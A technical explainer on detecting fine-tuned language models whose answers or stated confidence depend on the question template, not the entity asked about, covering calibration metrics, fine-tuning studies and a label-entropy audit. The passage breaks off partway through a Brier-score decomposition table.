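# How to detect a fine-tuned language model that answers from the question template instead of the entity

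## What the shortcut is and how it differs from using the entity

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and adjusts it on examples of one behaviour, such as answering trivia questions, declining to answer when it doesn't know the fact, or writing a probability next to each answer. Sometimes the model learns a simpler shortcut than the developer intended, and its output depends on the kind of question instead of the entity the question asks about. We call this failure template lookup.

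Suppose a model fine-tuned to state its confidence answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" and adds "80%". It also adds 80% for Palau and every other country. It adds 20% to every answer to "Where was X born?", even for the pianist Glenn Gould, whose birthplace it correctly gives as Toronto every time. The answers change with the country or person, but the confidence stays the same for every question of the same form. These numbers may be right on average, perhaps because the model gets four in five capitals and one in five birthplaces right, but they carry no information about France, Palau or Gould.

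### Entities, relations and templates

The terms used here come from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Glenn Gould, instrument played, piano). Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, turned such triples into queries for a language model by giving each relation one sentence with a blank in it. The entity is the subject of the triple, the thing a question is about, such as Gould. The relation is the attribute the question asks for, such as birthplace or capital. A template is the fixed wording that expresses a relation, with a slot for the entity.

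A relation can have more than one template. *UniArk* (2024) gives "The capital of [X] is [Y]" as one wording for the relation "capital" and notes that other sentences with a similar meaning would also work. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used five wordings for each of 60 relations. Template lookup includes both reacting to the wording and reacting to the attribute behind it, and a test with only one wording per relation can't distinguish them.

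Write r for the relation, in whatever wording it arrives, and e for the entity. A lookup computes

output = f(r)

whereas a model that uses the entity computes

output = f(r, e).

Replacing Gould with Marie Curie does not change f(r). For models that sample their output at random, lookup means that the probabilities of the possible outputs are the same for every entity, even if the outputs vary from run to run.

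Real models often fall between these two cases. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the behaviour of BERT, an early language model from Google, as "guided guessing", in which the template mostly determines the distribution over answers and the entity shifts it slightly. A model can also use the entity for one output and ignore it for another. In the example with the capitals, the answer is f(r, e) but the confidence is f(r), which doesn't depend on the entity, so a check on whether the model "uses the entity" has to specify which output it means.

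### What the fixed output can be

A model that ignores the entity may still give an answer. For example, it may name the same large city whenever it is asked where someone was born. Researchers have long used this strategy for comparison. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced the LAMA test of factual recall, includes a baseline that ranks words by how often they are the right answer for a relation, regardless of the subject. The baseline's score is the highest a model could get by always predicting the same objects for a relation.

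BERT answered from the template to a fair extent. Cao and colleagues built a second test with the same 41 relations as LAMA, in which every possible answer to a relation is equally common. On average, the five most common correct answers to a relation cover 7.78% of its questions, but BERT's five most common predictions covered more than 52%, much as they had on LAMA. Its precision dropped from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on the new test. This model had not been fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show what fine-tuning adds. Kazemi and colleagues give a small example of that effect. A pretrained model correctly completed "Marat Makhmutov was born in" with "Moscow", but after fine-tuning it answered "Baku", although each city was the answer to five of the birthplace queries in the training data. Over-predicting one answer across many queries is weaker than a complete lookup, but it is enough to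 overwrite a fact that the model had.

The fixed output may instead be a confidence value, as with the 80% and the 20%. Such values can easily arise from the training targets. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state confidence in its arithmetic, and as the target for each question they used the model's average accuracy on questions of that type. Every question of a given type therefore had the same target. They note that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low-confidence target because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. A model could fit these targets by learning only the average for each question type, but Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 picked up more than surface features of the questions.

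The model may also answer "I don't know" to every birthplace question, including the one about Gould. The nearest experiment is by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They measured how unfamiliar trivia questions were to the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by sampling 12 answers to each and counting the wrong ones, then fine-tuned the model on the questions. When they put "I don't know" labels on the unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned model declined more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of labels regardless of familiarity, the model's rate of declining no longer varied with familiarity. The trivia questions do not come from a handful of templates, so this uniform rate of declining is similar to template lookup but cruder.

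### Calibration and discrimination

Three scores are common in this field, and they give very different results when a model's confidence is fixed. Suppose the model answers ten questions about capitals, gets eight right, and assigns 80% confidence to every answer.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

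ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. All ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE = 1 × |0.80 − 0.80| = 0, a perfect score.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence pᵢ and the correctness cᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

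Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

For the ten capitals this gives (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a plainer reading than its name suggests. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. Ties count half:

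AUROC = Pr(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ Pr(p⁺ = p⁻)

where p⁺ is the confidence of a random correct answer and p⁻ that of a random wrong one. Eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs, every one a tie, so AUROC = (16 × ½) / 16 = 0.5, the value of a coin flip.

A second model with the same ten answers gives 95% to the eight right ones and 20% to the two wrong ones.

| Score | 80% for all ten | 95% for right answers, 20% for wrong ones |
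|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

The second model is clearly better, but it has the worse ECE because its numbers are slightly off (it should have written 100% and 0%), while the first model's single number matches the average exactly. ECE measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. AUROC measures discrimination, which is whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that always predicts its average accuracy can look well calibrated without showing which answers are likely to be wrong.

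AUROC depends only on ranking, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, which makes it harder to game but also harder to interpret. Kissling and colleagues use 0.25 as the Brier score of an uninformative baseline that always states 50%. The capital lookup scores 0.16, which is much better than that baseline, but only because capitals are easy for this model. When questions from several relations are pooled, even AUROC can rise well above 0.5 for a lookup, because it ranks answers from easier relations above answers from harder ones.

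Training can improve a model's calibration without making its confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its confidence among a few frequently used values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. The training questions were mathematical problems, with no breakdown by relation, so this result is related to template lookup but is not an example of it.

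### When depending on the relation is reasonable

The relation is still useful evidence, because some relations are harder than others. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) plots how often Llama-3-8B answers correctly in each domain of ParaRel, a collection of templated fact questions whose domains are relations such as "field of work". The rates cluster towards 0 or 1 rather than near one half. Part of the spread comes from faulty answer keys (ParaRel accepts only "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he also worked in mathematics and medicine), but the relation still helps predict whether an answer will be marked correct.

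Seo and colleagues separate two sources of information in such a forecast. Question-side information is whatever anyone could infer from the question without access to the model, such as that capitals are easier than birthplaces. Model-side information is specific to the model, such as whether it has the fact in question. A relation average is a sensible starting point. For an obscure person about whom the model has no other information, 20% may be the best available forecast, so a constant output does not prove that something is wrong.

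The shortcut becomes a fault when accuracy differs between entities within the relation and the model has usable information about that difference which its output leaves out. Gould's birthplace meets both conditions. The model gets most birthplaces wrong, but it answers "Toronto" for Gould every time, whereas for an unknown person it might name a different city on each run. This consistency is useful but imperfect information, since a model can also repeat a wrong answer.

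There is decent evidence that training can bring out such information. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On topics held out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. Some of that gain may come from the change of method, because the trained models gave their estimates through an added numerical readout instead of in words. Some may also come from learning which kinds of question are hard, since the correlation pools many kinds. Still, the correlation reached 0.99 for one of the models on arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning for confidence must produce a lookup.

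A model also doesn't need to state a different confidence on each attempt at the same question to count as using the entity. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) distinguishes difficulty, which is a property of the question, from correctness, which is a property of one attempt. A confidence stated before the model answers can reflect only difficulty, so Finlay and colleagues train it to match the model's success rate over repeated attempts at that question. If a model gives 95% for Gould's birthplace on every run and 10% for a minor poet's, it is using the entity, even on the rare run where it gets Gould's birthplace wrong.

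### What the user loses

People ask a model for its confidence to judge how far to trust a particular answer. With a lookup, the reader sees 20% beside "Toronto" and the same 20% beside a pure guess about someone else. An application that displays only answers above 50% would show every capital, including the wrong ones, and hide every birthplace the model gets right. Seo and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that is weak on history in general but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that relies on the subject area would predict that the model does not know about him. Developers can still use the average for each relation to see where the model needs work, but it doesn't help someone asking about Lincoln decide whether to accept the answer.

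## How fine-tuning teaches the template, and how to check the training labels

A training set built from templates gives a model far more practice with the templates than with the entities. Kazemi and colleagues fine-tuned on 30,000 queries from 41 relations, with one wording per relation. That is about 730 queries per template, but a given person normally appears only once under each.

### Why the template is easier to learn

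Training adjusts the model's weights a little after each batch of examples to make the right labels more probable. Suppose London is the right answer to 6% of the birthplace questions in the training set. Every birthplace question pushes the model towards the overall mix of birthplaces, with London at 6%, whoever the question is about. These pushes add up over a few hundred questions, while learning about one particular person helps with only one question.

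Whether fine-tuning teaches the model to use the entity depends on what pretraining stored about it. If the weights already encode Gould's birthplace, fine-tuning can strengthen a general process of retrieving the stored birthplace of whoever the question names, which also helps on hundreds of questions. If the model has stored nothing about a person, retrieval returns noise. The best available guess is then the usual mix of answers for the template, unless the model memorises that person from the training example itself, which takes repeated passes over the data.

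This order of learning is easiest to see in models trained from scratch. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They compared the models' loss on the attribute values with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss possible using only how common each value is, with no information about individuals. The models reached this baseline very early and stayed there for a period almost directly proportional to the number of people in the data. They learned which attributes belonged to which person only after this plateau.

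During the first phase, the models' attention (the mechanism that weights earlier words when predicting the next one) gave little weight to the name and more to the words that indicate the attribute. Zucchet and colleagues then restarted training with attention patterns copied from an earlier run. The new model skipped the plateau when the patterns came from after it, but learned more slowly with patterns from the first phase than with untrained ones. So learning the template first can hinder learning the entity. Fine-tuning, though, starts with a model that already has the machinery for retrieving facts about people it knows.

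### What happens when the training answers change

Kazemi and colleagues tested how strongly a fine-tuned model picks up the mix of answers in its training data. They used T5, a Google language model that fills in blanks, in a version with 11 billion parameters. They built three pairings of training and test data, which differ in how well the training answers match the test answers:

- In the low-mismatch pairing, both sets are natural samples of Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The model trains on a set called LPAQA and the test is LAMA.
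- In the medium-mismatch pairing, the test is LAMA again, but the training data come from the balanced set that Cao and colleagues built, in which every answer to a relation is equally common.
- In the high-mismatch pairing, no answer in the test set ever appears as an answer in training.

Two measures describe how well the training answers match the test answers. Coverage is the share of distinct test answers that also occur as training answers. (The paper calls it "entity coverage", but it counts answers, not the entities that the questions ask about.) The Pearson correlation measures whether answers that are frequent in training are also frequent in the test, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The model's score is Hit@1, the percentage of queries for which its top answer is right, averaged over relations.

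| Pairing | Coverage | Correlation | Zero-shot | Ten examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mismatch | 83.8% | 0.68 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| Medium mismatch | 95.8% | 0.30 | 35.2 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| High mismatch | 0% | −0.02 | 19.5 | 27.0 | 18.0 |

"Zero-shot" means the pretrained model without any examples. Fine-tuning raised the score by 16.7 points in the first pairing and 8.4 in the second, and lowered it by 1.5 in the third. The first two rows give the most direct comparison because they share a test set. About half of the benefit of fine-tuning disappeared when the training answers no longer had their natural frequencies. The third row uses a different test set, but the model did much better on it with ten training examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on 30,000. A 60-million-parameter T5 showed the same pattern more strongly, and its score in the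 high-mismatch pairing fell from 12.6 to 5.9.

To see where the losses came from, Kazemi and colleagues picked ten common cities, such as London and Tokyo, and ten rare ones, such as Tirana and Parma. The list is a bit rough, since two of the "rare cities" are Myanmar and Kentucky. After fine-tuning on the balanced answers, the model named the rare places about six times as often. When it named one, it was right 14.4% of the time, down from 47.9% for the pretrained model. These are percentages of the questions the model answered with a rare place, not of the questions where a rare place was correct. Because the model named rare places so much more often, it gave nearly twice as many correct rare answers as before, along with many more wrong ones.

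Accuracy for the common cities rose from 41.2% to 68.5% because the fine-tuned model named them less often, and apparently only when the entity gave good evidence for them. A model that only looked up answers by template could not be selective in this way. The fine-tuned model was still using the entity, but its starting guess for each relation had moved towards the training answers.

On the high-mismatch test, the pretrained model got 63 of 1,068 birthplaces right. After fine-tuning, it got 60 of those 63 wrong, and in 59 cases the new answer was one seen in training. The test is designed so that no answer seen in training is correct. On the LAMA birthplace questions, the pretrained model got 115 of 944 right. Fine-tuning raised this to 215 with natural answer frequencies, but only to 122 with balanced ones. Part of the gain was unrelated to frequency, because fine-tuning also taught the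 model to answer with a city, where the pretrained model had often named the right country, or even a year.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the model's answers but did not ask it for a confidence. A set with equally common answers also probably contains more obscure facts than a natural sample, so some of the damage may come from training on facts the model barely knew. They then tested two remedies: averaging the fine-tuned model's scores with those of the original, and mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data.

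### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues proposed a general account of what a model learns from examples it knows nothing about. It can't connect the question to the label, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of label such questions tend to have. They define the best guess of this sort as

P_unf = argmin_P Σ_{i ∈ D_unf} L(P, sᵢ)

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the label (or other training signal) of example i, L is the loss, and P is a single distribution over outputs that the model uses for every example in D_unf. The question does not appear on the right-hand side, so the guess does not depend on it. They hypothesize that fine-tuned models learn P_unf and fall back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

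The usual fine-tuning loss is cross-entropy. If n_y of the N unfamiliar examples have the label y, and P is the model's blind guess for all of them, the total loss is −Σ_y n_y log P(y). This is smallest when P(y) = n_y / N, so the best blind guess matches the proportions of the labels in those examples.

They first tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, and made half of the training examples familiar and half unfamiliar. They trained one model on data where all four letters were equally common in both halves. They trained a second model with the same familiar examples, but the right answers to its unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar,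 the first model drifted towards 25% for each letter and the second towards 50% B and 50% C. This is good evidence that the labels on unfamiliar examples determine the model's fallback answers, because only those labels differed between the two models.

The second test was the trivia experiment mentioned earlier, which used "I don't know" labels and the TriviaQA question set. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of its 12 sampled answers were wrong. The table also includes a model trained only on true answers.

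| Training labels | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer for every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The true answer for familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity | The same mix of answers and "I don't know" as on familiar questions |

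The third model is the control. It rules out the number of "I don't know" labels as the reason the second model declined on the right questions. The second model did so because its labels matched something it could detect internally, which was whether it had already learned the answer.

Reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for each output instead of a target to copy, produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because declining could never be better than guessing. It increasingly declined when "I don't know" scored 0. With that reward, answering is better than declining only if the answer's probability p of being right is above 60%, since the average reward for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

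They also trained models to predict whether a given answer was correct, which is the closest they came to training a model to estimate its confidence. At test time, the model tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar training examples had been correct answers, and as incorrect if they had all been incorrect.

### From one guess to one guess per relation

The blind guess in these experiments is the same for every unfamiliar question. A model that uses template lookup would instead make a different guess for each relation, such as 80% for capitals and 20% for birthplaces. Kang and colleagues did not test this case, so what follows is an inference from their formula.

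A model that knows nothing about the person in a question can still read the template. It can therefore minimise the loss separately for each relation r:

P_r = argmin_P Σ_{i ∈ D_unf, rᵢ = r} L(P, sᵢ)

Making one guess per relation can never give a higher loss than making a single guess for all questions, since the model could choose the same P for every relation. The loss is lower whenever the labels differ between relations. For example, if 100 unfamiliar questions about capitals all have the label "80%" and 100 about birthplaces all have the label "20%", the best single guess gives each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 per question. One guess per relation brings the loss to zero.

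The same reasoning applies to the rewards above. If a model is right about 80% of capitals, always answering earns an average of 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1 point per question. If it is right about 20% of birthplaces, always answering loses an average of 2 points per question, so always declining is better. A model with access only to the relation would decline every birthplace question, including the one about Gould.

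The inference seems fairly safe as a claim about what reduces the loss, but it doesn't show that a real fine-tuned model will end up behaving that way. Zucchet and colleagues found that models first learn a separate answer distribution for each attribute, but those models had no earlier knowledge to draw on. The hypothesis predicts that a pretrained model will use what it knows about familiar entities, so we should expect it to fall back on the template only for the others. It would become a complete lookup only if something also made it give the template's guess for familiar entities.

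### Little-known facts and attention to the entity

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that training a model on facts it barely knows teaches it to pay less attention to entities in general, even ones it knows well. This would explain why it answers from the template instead.

They worked the idea out in a very small model, a transformer with one layer. When it answers a question, its score for each possible answer is a weighted sum of what it has stored for the entity and what it has stored for the template:

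score = A_e · v(e) + A_t · v(t)

The weights A_e and A_t are the attention to the entity and to the template, and they add up to 1. The vectors v(e) and v(t) hold a score for each possible answer. The paper calls the correct answer's score in v(e) the "salience" of the fact, and proves that salience grows as the fact appears more often in pretraining.

An example with invented numbers shows how attention can hide a fact. Suppose the question is "What is Marie Curie's occupation?" The entity contributes 4 to the score for "physicist" and 1 to the score for "actor". The template contributes 1 for "physicist" and 3 for "actor", because actors are common in such questions. With attention weights of 0.5 each, "physicist" wins by 2.5 to 2. If the weight on the entity drops to 0.2 and the weight on the template rises to 0.8, "actor" wins by 2.6 to 1.6, although the stored fact hasn't changed. If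 the entity contributed 10 for "physicist" instead of 4, "physicist" would still win, by 2.8 to 2.6. So when attention shifts away from the entity, it hides weakly stored facts first.

Fine-tuning can cause that shift. In the one-layer model, each training example moves attention towards whichever part of the question does more to support the right answer, in proportion to

R_e − R_t, where R_e = (a − q) · v(e) and R_t = (a − q) · v(t)

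Here a is a vector with a 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere, and q is the model's current prediction. For an obscure actor, v(e) contains almost nothing useful, while v(t) already favours "actor". R_t is then larger, and attention moves to the template. Because all occupation questions share this template, attention to the entity also drops for Curie. Well-known facts have the opposite effect, so the two effects can cancel out in a mixed training set.

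In a simulation where the model had seen every fact during pretraining, fine-tuning on the most popular facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular. The gap appeared even though the pretrained model could recall all the facts in their original format, and it shrank with more pretraining. Fine-tuning on weakly stored facts was therefore enough to harm accuracy, even though none of the facts were new to the model.

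Their best test on a real language model varies the popularity of the entities while keeping the relations and answers fixed. They took three relations from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and kept only the questions with the most common answer for each relation. Every country question had the answer "USA", every sport question "soccer" and every occupation question "actor". They split these questions into a popular half and an unpopular half, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each, and tested both models on questions with other answers. The pretrained model scored 20.1%, the model trained on popular entities 44.5%, and the one trained on unpopular entities 37.4%. Both halves had the same labels, so label frequency can't explain the 7-point gap between the fine-tuned models, as it could have in the T5 experiments.

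A lookup from template to answer would have fit these training sets perfectly, since the answer to every occupation question was "actor". The same lookup would have scored zero on the test questions, yet both models got more than a third of them right. So training on labels that the template predicts perfectly does not necessarily make a pretrained model ignore the entity, at least with the amount of training used here. Ghosal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and stopping point for each training set, and less careful tuning might have produced worse results.

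They also measured attention in the two Llama models. The one trained on popular entities attended more to the entity's name, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation, since they did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed. On full datasets, training on the better-known half of the facts beat training on the lesser-known half by 6% on PopQA, 4% on EntityQuestions (template questions built from Wikipedia facts) and 7% on MMLU's history questions. A random half did only slightly worse than the better-known half, which fits the claim that well-known facts undo the shift.

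### What later experiments add

The basic finding has held up in newer models. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that the model either knew or didn't know. The models trained on known facts did better on each dataset's own test. On EntityQuestions, the Llama base model scored 40.3% after training on known facts and 28.3% after training on unknown ones. The gap remained large when the test questions were reworded, which suggests that the damage doesn't depend on one exact wording.

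But most of the missing knowledge was still in the model. With worked examples in the prompt, the same two models scored 43.5% and 41.6% on EntityQuestions, shrinking the gap from 12 points to 2. This comparison somewhat favours the model trained on unknown facts, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for that model. On MMLU, examples in the prompt sometimes widened the gap. Still, the EntityQuestions result is hard to explain if fine-tuning erased the facts, and fits well with fine-tuning having made them harder to reach.

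The evidence for the attention mechanism is weaker. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts from EntityQuestions. They then tested the models on well-known facts that were not in the training data. In the smallest model, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not drop like this when they trained on known facts only.

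They repeated the training with parts of the model frozen. A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, and much research treats the feed-forward layers as the main store of facts.

| Parts trained | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

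Training only the attention layers did almost no harm, though it should have reproduced the drop if the main cause were attention turning away from the entity. That shift in attention is therefore not needed to explain the drop in this experiment. The result doesn't refute Ghosal and colleagues' theory, because half of the training facts were well known and should have counteracted the shift, and the held-out facts were the strongly stored kind that the theory expects to survive. Zucchet and colleagues also locate the damage from fine-tuning on new people in the feed-forward layers, where the training quickly corrupts stored associations.

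Kaplan and colleagues offer a different explanation, interference between similar names. They taught models which countries invented places were in, so every new fact used the same relation. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names but never by more than 4 with random codes, although the model learned both kinds of fact completely. With 10,000 new facts, the drop grew steadily with the similarity between the new names and real ones, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece seems to make the model more likely to place Milan in Greece too.

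A model that had learned to ignore the place would have done equally badly after either kind of training, so lower accuracy after fine-tuning is not in itself a sign of template lookup. The wrong answers are more informative. If they are mostly labels that were common for that template in training, the template is the likely cause. If they vary by entity and resemble the answers for similar names, interference is more likely.

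### Auditing the training labels

A developer can find out before training how far the template alone would get. The audit needs only the training file. Group the examples by template, and for each template count how often each label occurs. Then compute two numbers, the share of the most frequent label and the entropy of the labels:

H(Y | T = t) = −Σ_y p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t)

where p(y | t) is the fraction of examples with template t that have the label y. The share is the accuracy of a model that always gives the same output for that template. The entropy, measured in bits, is 0 if all the labels are the same and rises as they become more varied.

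Before the count, "USA" and "United States" should be merged into one label, and confidence values such as 79%, 80% and 81% should go into one bin, or the labels will look more varied than they are. If a relation has several wordings, it helps to run the count once by wording and once by relation. Results for templates with only a few examples should be read with caution, since four examples can't give more than 2 bits of entropy, however varied the true labels are. If the model produces both an answer and a confidence, the labels for each need a separate audit.

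The table shows five invented templates with 100 training examples each.

| Template and output | Labels | Top share | Entropy (bits) | What it warns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of X?", confidence | "80%" × 100 | 100% | 0 | The lookup fits the training data perfectly |
| "Where was X born?", answer | "I don't know" × 90, ten cities once each | 90% | 0.80 | The model may decline for everyone |
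| "Which instrument did X play?", answer | piano 60, guitar 20, violin 10, drums 10 | 60% | 1.57 | The model may fall back on "piano" when unsure |
| "What is X's occupation?", answer or decline | answer 50, "I don't know" 50 | 50% | 1.00 | The declines may not match what the model knows |
| "In which country is X?", answer | 50 countries, twice each | 2% | 5.64 | The model may name rare countries too often |

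The first row is the most serious case. It occurs when the confidence target is the average accuracy for a category, so the labels don't reward the model for telling Palau from France. A zero in this column means only that the shortcut is available. The "USA", "soccer" and "actor" data of Ghosal and colleagues would also have scored zero, yet the models trained on them still used the entity on many questions. Pretraining teaches a model to answer from the entity, which may protect its answers from the shortcut. Stated confidence probably doesn't get the same protection, because few pretraining texts attach a probability to a fact.

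High entropy doesn't rule out the problem either. No answer dominates in the last row, but the same was true of the balanced training set in the T5 experiments, and the model trained on it still over-predicted rare places. For answers, the useful comparison is between label frequencies in training and those expected in use.

The fourth row needs one more step. Half of its labels are "I don't know", and the entropy is the same whether those labels are on people the model usually gets wrong or on people picked at random. You can tell these cases apart by sampling several answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning, as Kang and colleagues did, and splitting the examples by how often the answers are correct. Suppose the model is usually right for 50 of the people and usually wrong for the other 50. If 5 people in the first group and 45 in the second have the label "I don't know",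 the entropy within each group is only 0.47 bits, so the model's accuracy before fine-tuning predicts most of the labels. If each group has 25, the entropy stays at 1 bit, and the model can only learn to decline half the time, like the third TriviaQA model. The same split works for confidence targets, which should be higher for the people the model usually gets right.

Neither number has an established threshold. They are most useful for ranking the templates, so that someone can read the examples from the worst ones before paying for a training run.

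The entropy is also useful during training as the "no knowledge" baseline that Zucchet and colleagues used. Training software usually reports loss in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats, so the baseline for the instrument template is 1.57 × 0.693 ≈ 1.09 nats. The loss to compare with it is the loss on questions about people who were not in the training data, summed over all the label's tokens. If this loss is clearly below 1.09 and the new questions have a similar mix of labels, the model is using information about the entity. A loss at or above 1.09 is ambiguous because a model that uses the entity but is overconfident in its wrong answers can also have a loss that high.

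## Why a calibration loss can accept the shortcut

An audit shows how well a lookup would fit the training labels, but whether the model ends up using one also depends on the loss. A lookup minimizes some losses, so training can't improve on it. Even when the loss is lower for a model that uses the entity, training can stop before the model learns to do so.

### Three predictors with the same ECE

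Suppose a model answers 100 questions about capitals and gets 80 right, then answers 100 about birthplaces and gets 20 right. These answers stay the same throughout the example, and only the confidence beside them changes. Three predictors supply it:

- The constant predictor gives 50% every time.
- The lookup gives 80% for every capital and 20% for every birthplace.
- The entity predictor uses what the model knows about each country or person. It gives 95% to 80 of the capitals, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are right. For birthplaces, it gives 80% to 20 people, with 16 right, and 5% to the other 80, with 4 right.

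| Predictor | ECE | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Lookup | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Entity | 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, averaged over the questions. As with the Brier score, lower is better. ECE is zero in every row because at each confidence value the share of right answers equals that value (for example, 76 of 80 is 95%).

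Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that confidence can be calibrated on one set of questions and miscalibrated on another. The constant predictor is miscalibrated when all the questions are about birthplaces, where its 50% is 30 points too high. The lookup remains calibrated on those questions because it is calibrated within each relation, but it fails when the mix of entities changes. For the 20 people to whom the entity predictor assigns 80%, the lookup's 20% is 60 points too low.

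Matta and colleagues make this point using the questions the model gets wrong, where any confidence above zero is miscalibrated. That test is too harsh, because the entity predictor would also fail it. A fairer test would use a subset chosen by something known in advance, such as how famous the person is.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score distinguishes the three predictors, and decomposing it shows where the differences come from. Allan Murphy published the decomposition in 1973. The steps below follow *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008).

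Group the answers by the confidence they received. Group k contains n_k answers, all with confidence p_k, and a share a_k of them is right. The squared error is (1 − p_k)² for the right answers and p_k² for the wrong ones, so the group's average is

a_k (1 − p_k)² + (1 − a_k) p_k² = (p_k − a_k)² + a_k (1 − a_k)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which remains even if the confidence equals the group's accuracy.

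The next step is to average over all N answers. The variance within the groups equals the total variance minus the variance between the groups' accuracies. With ā for the overall accuracy,

Σ_k (n_k / N) a_k (1 − a_k) = ā (1 − ā) − Σ_k (n_k / N) (a_k − ā)²

Putting the pieces together gives

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

reliability = Σ_k (n_k / N) (p_k − a_k)²

resolution = Σ_k (n_k / N) (a_k − ā)²

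uncertainty = ā (1 − ā)

Despite the name, a lower reliability value is better. Reliability squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while ECE takes their absolute values, so a predictor whose confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level scores zero on both. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, which ECE does not measure.

Resolution itself has two parts. Write a_r for the accuracy on relation r and n_r for its number of questions. Then

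resolution = Σ_r (n_r / N) (a_r − ā)² + Σ_r Σ_{k in r} (n_k / N) (a_k − a_r)²

The first part is the resolution between templates, which comes from knowing that capitals are easier than birthplaces. The second is the resolution within templates, which comes from telling one country or one person from another. (If a predictor uses the same confidence value in two relations, the answers need to be grouped by relation and value together for this split to work.)

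| Predictor | Reliability | Resolution between templates | Resolution within templates | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
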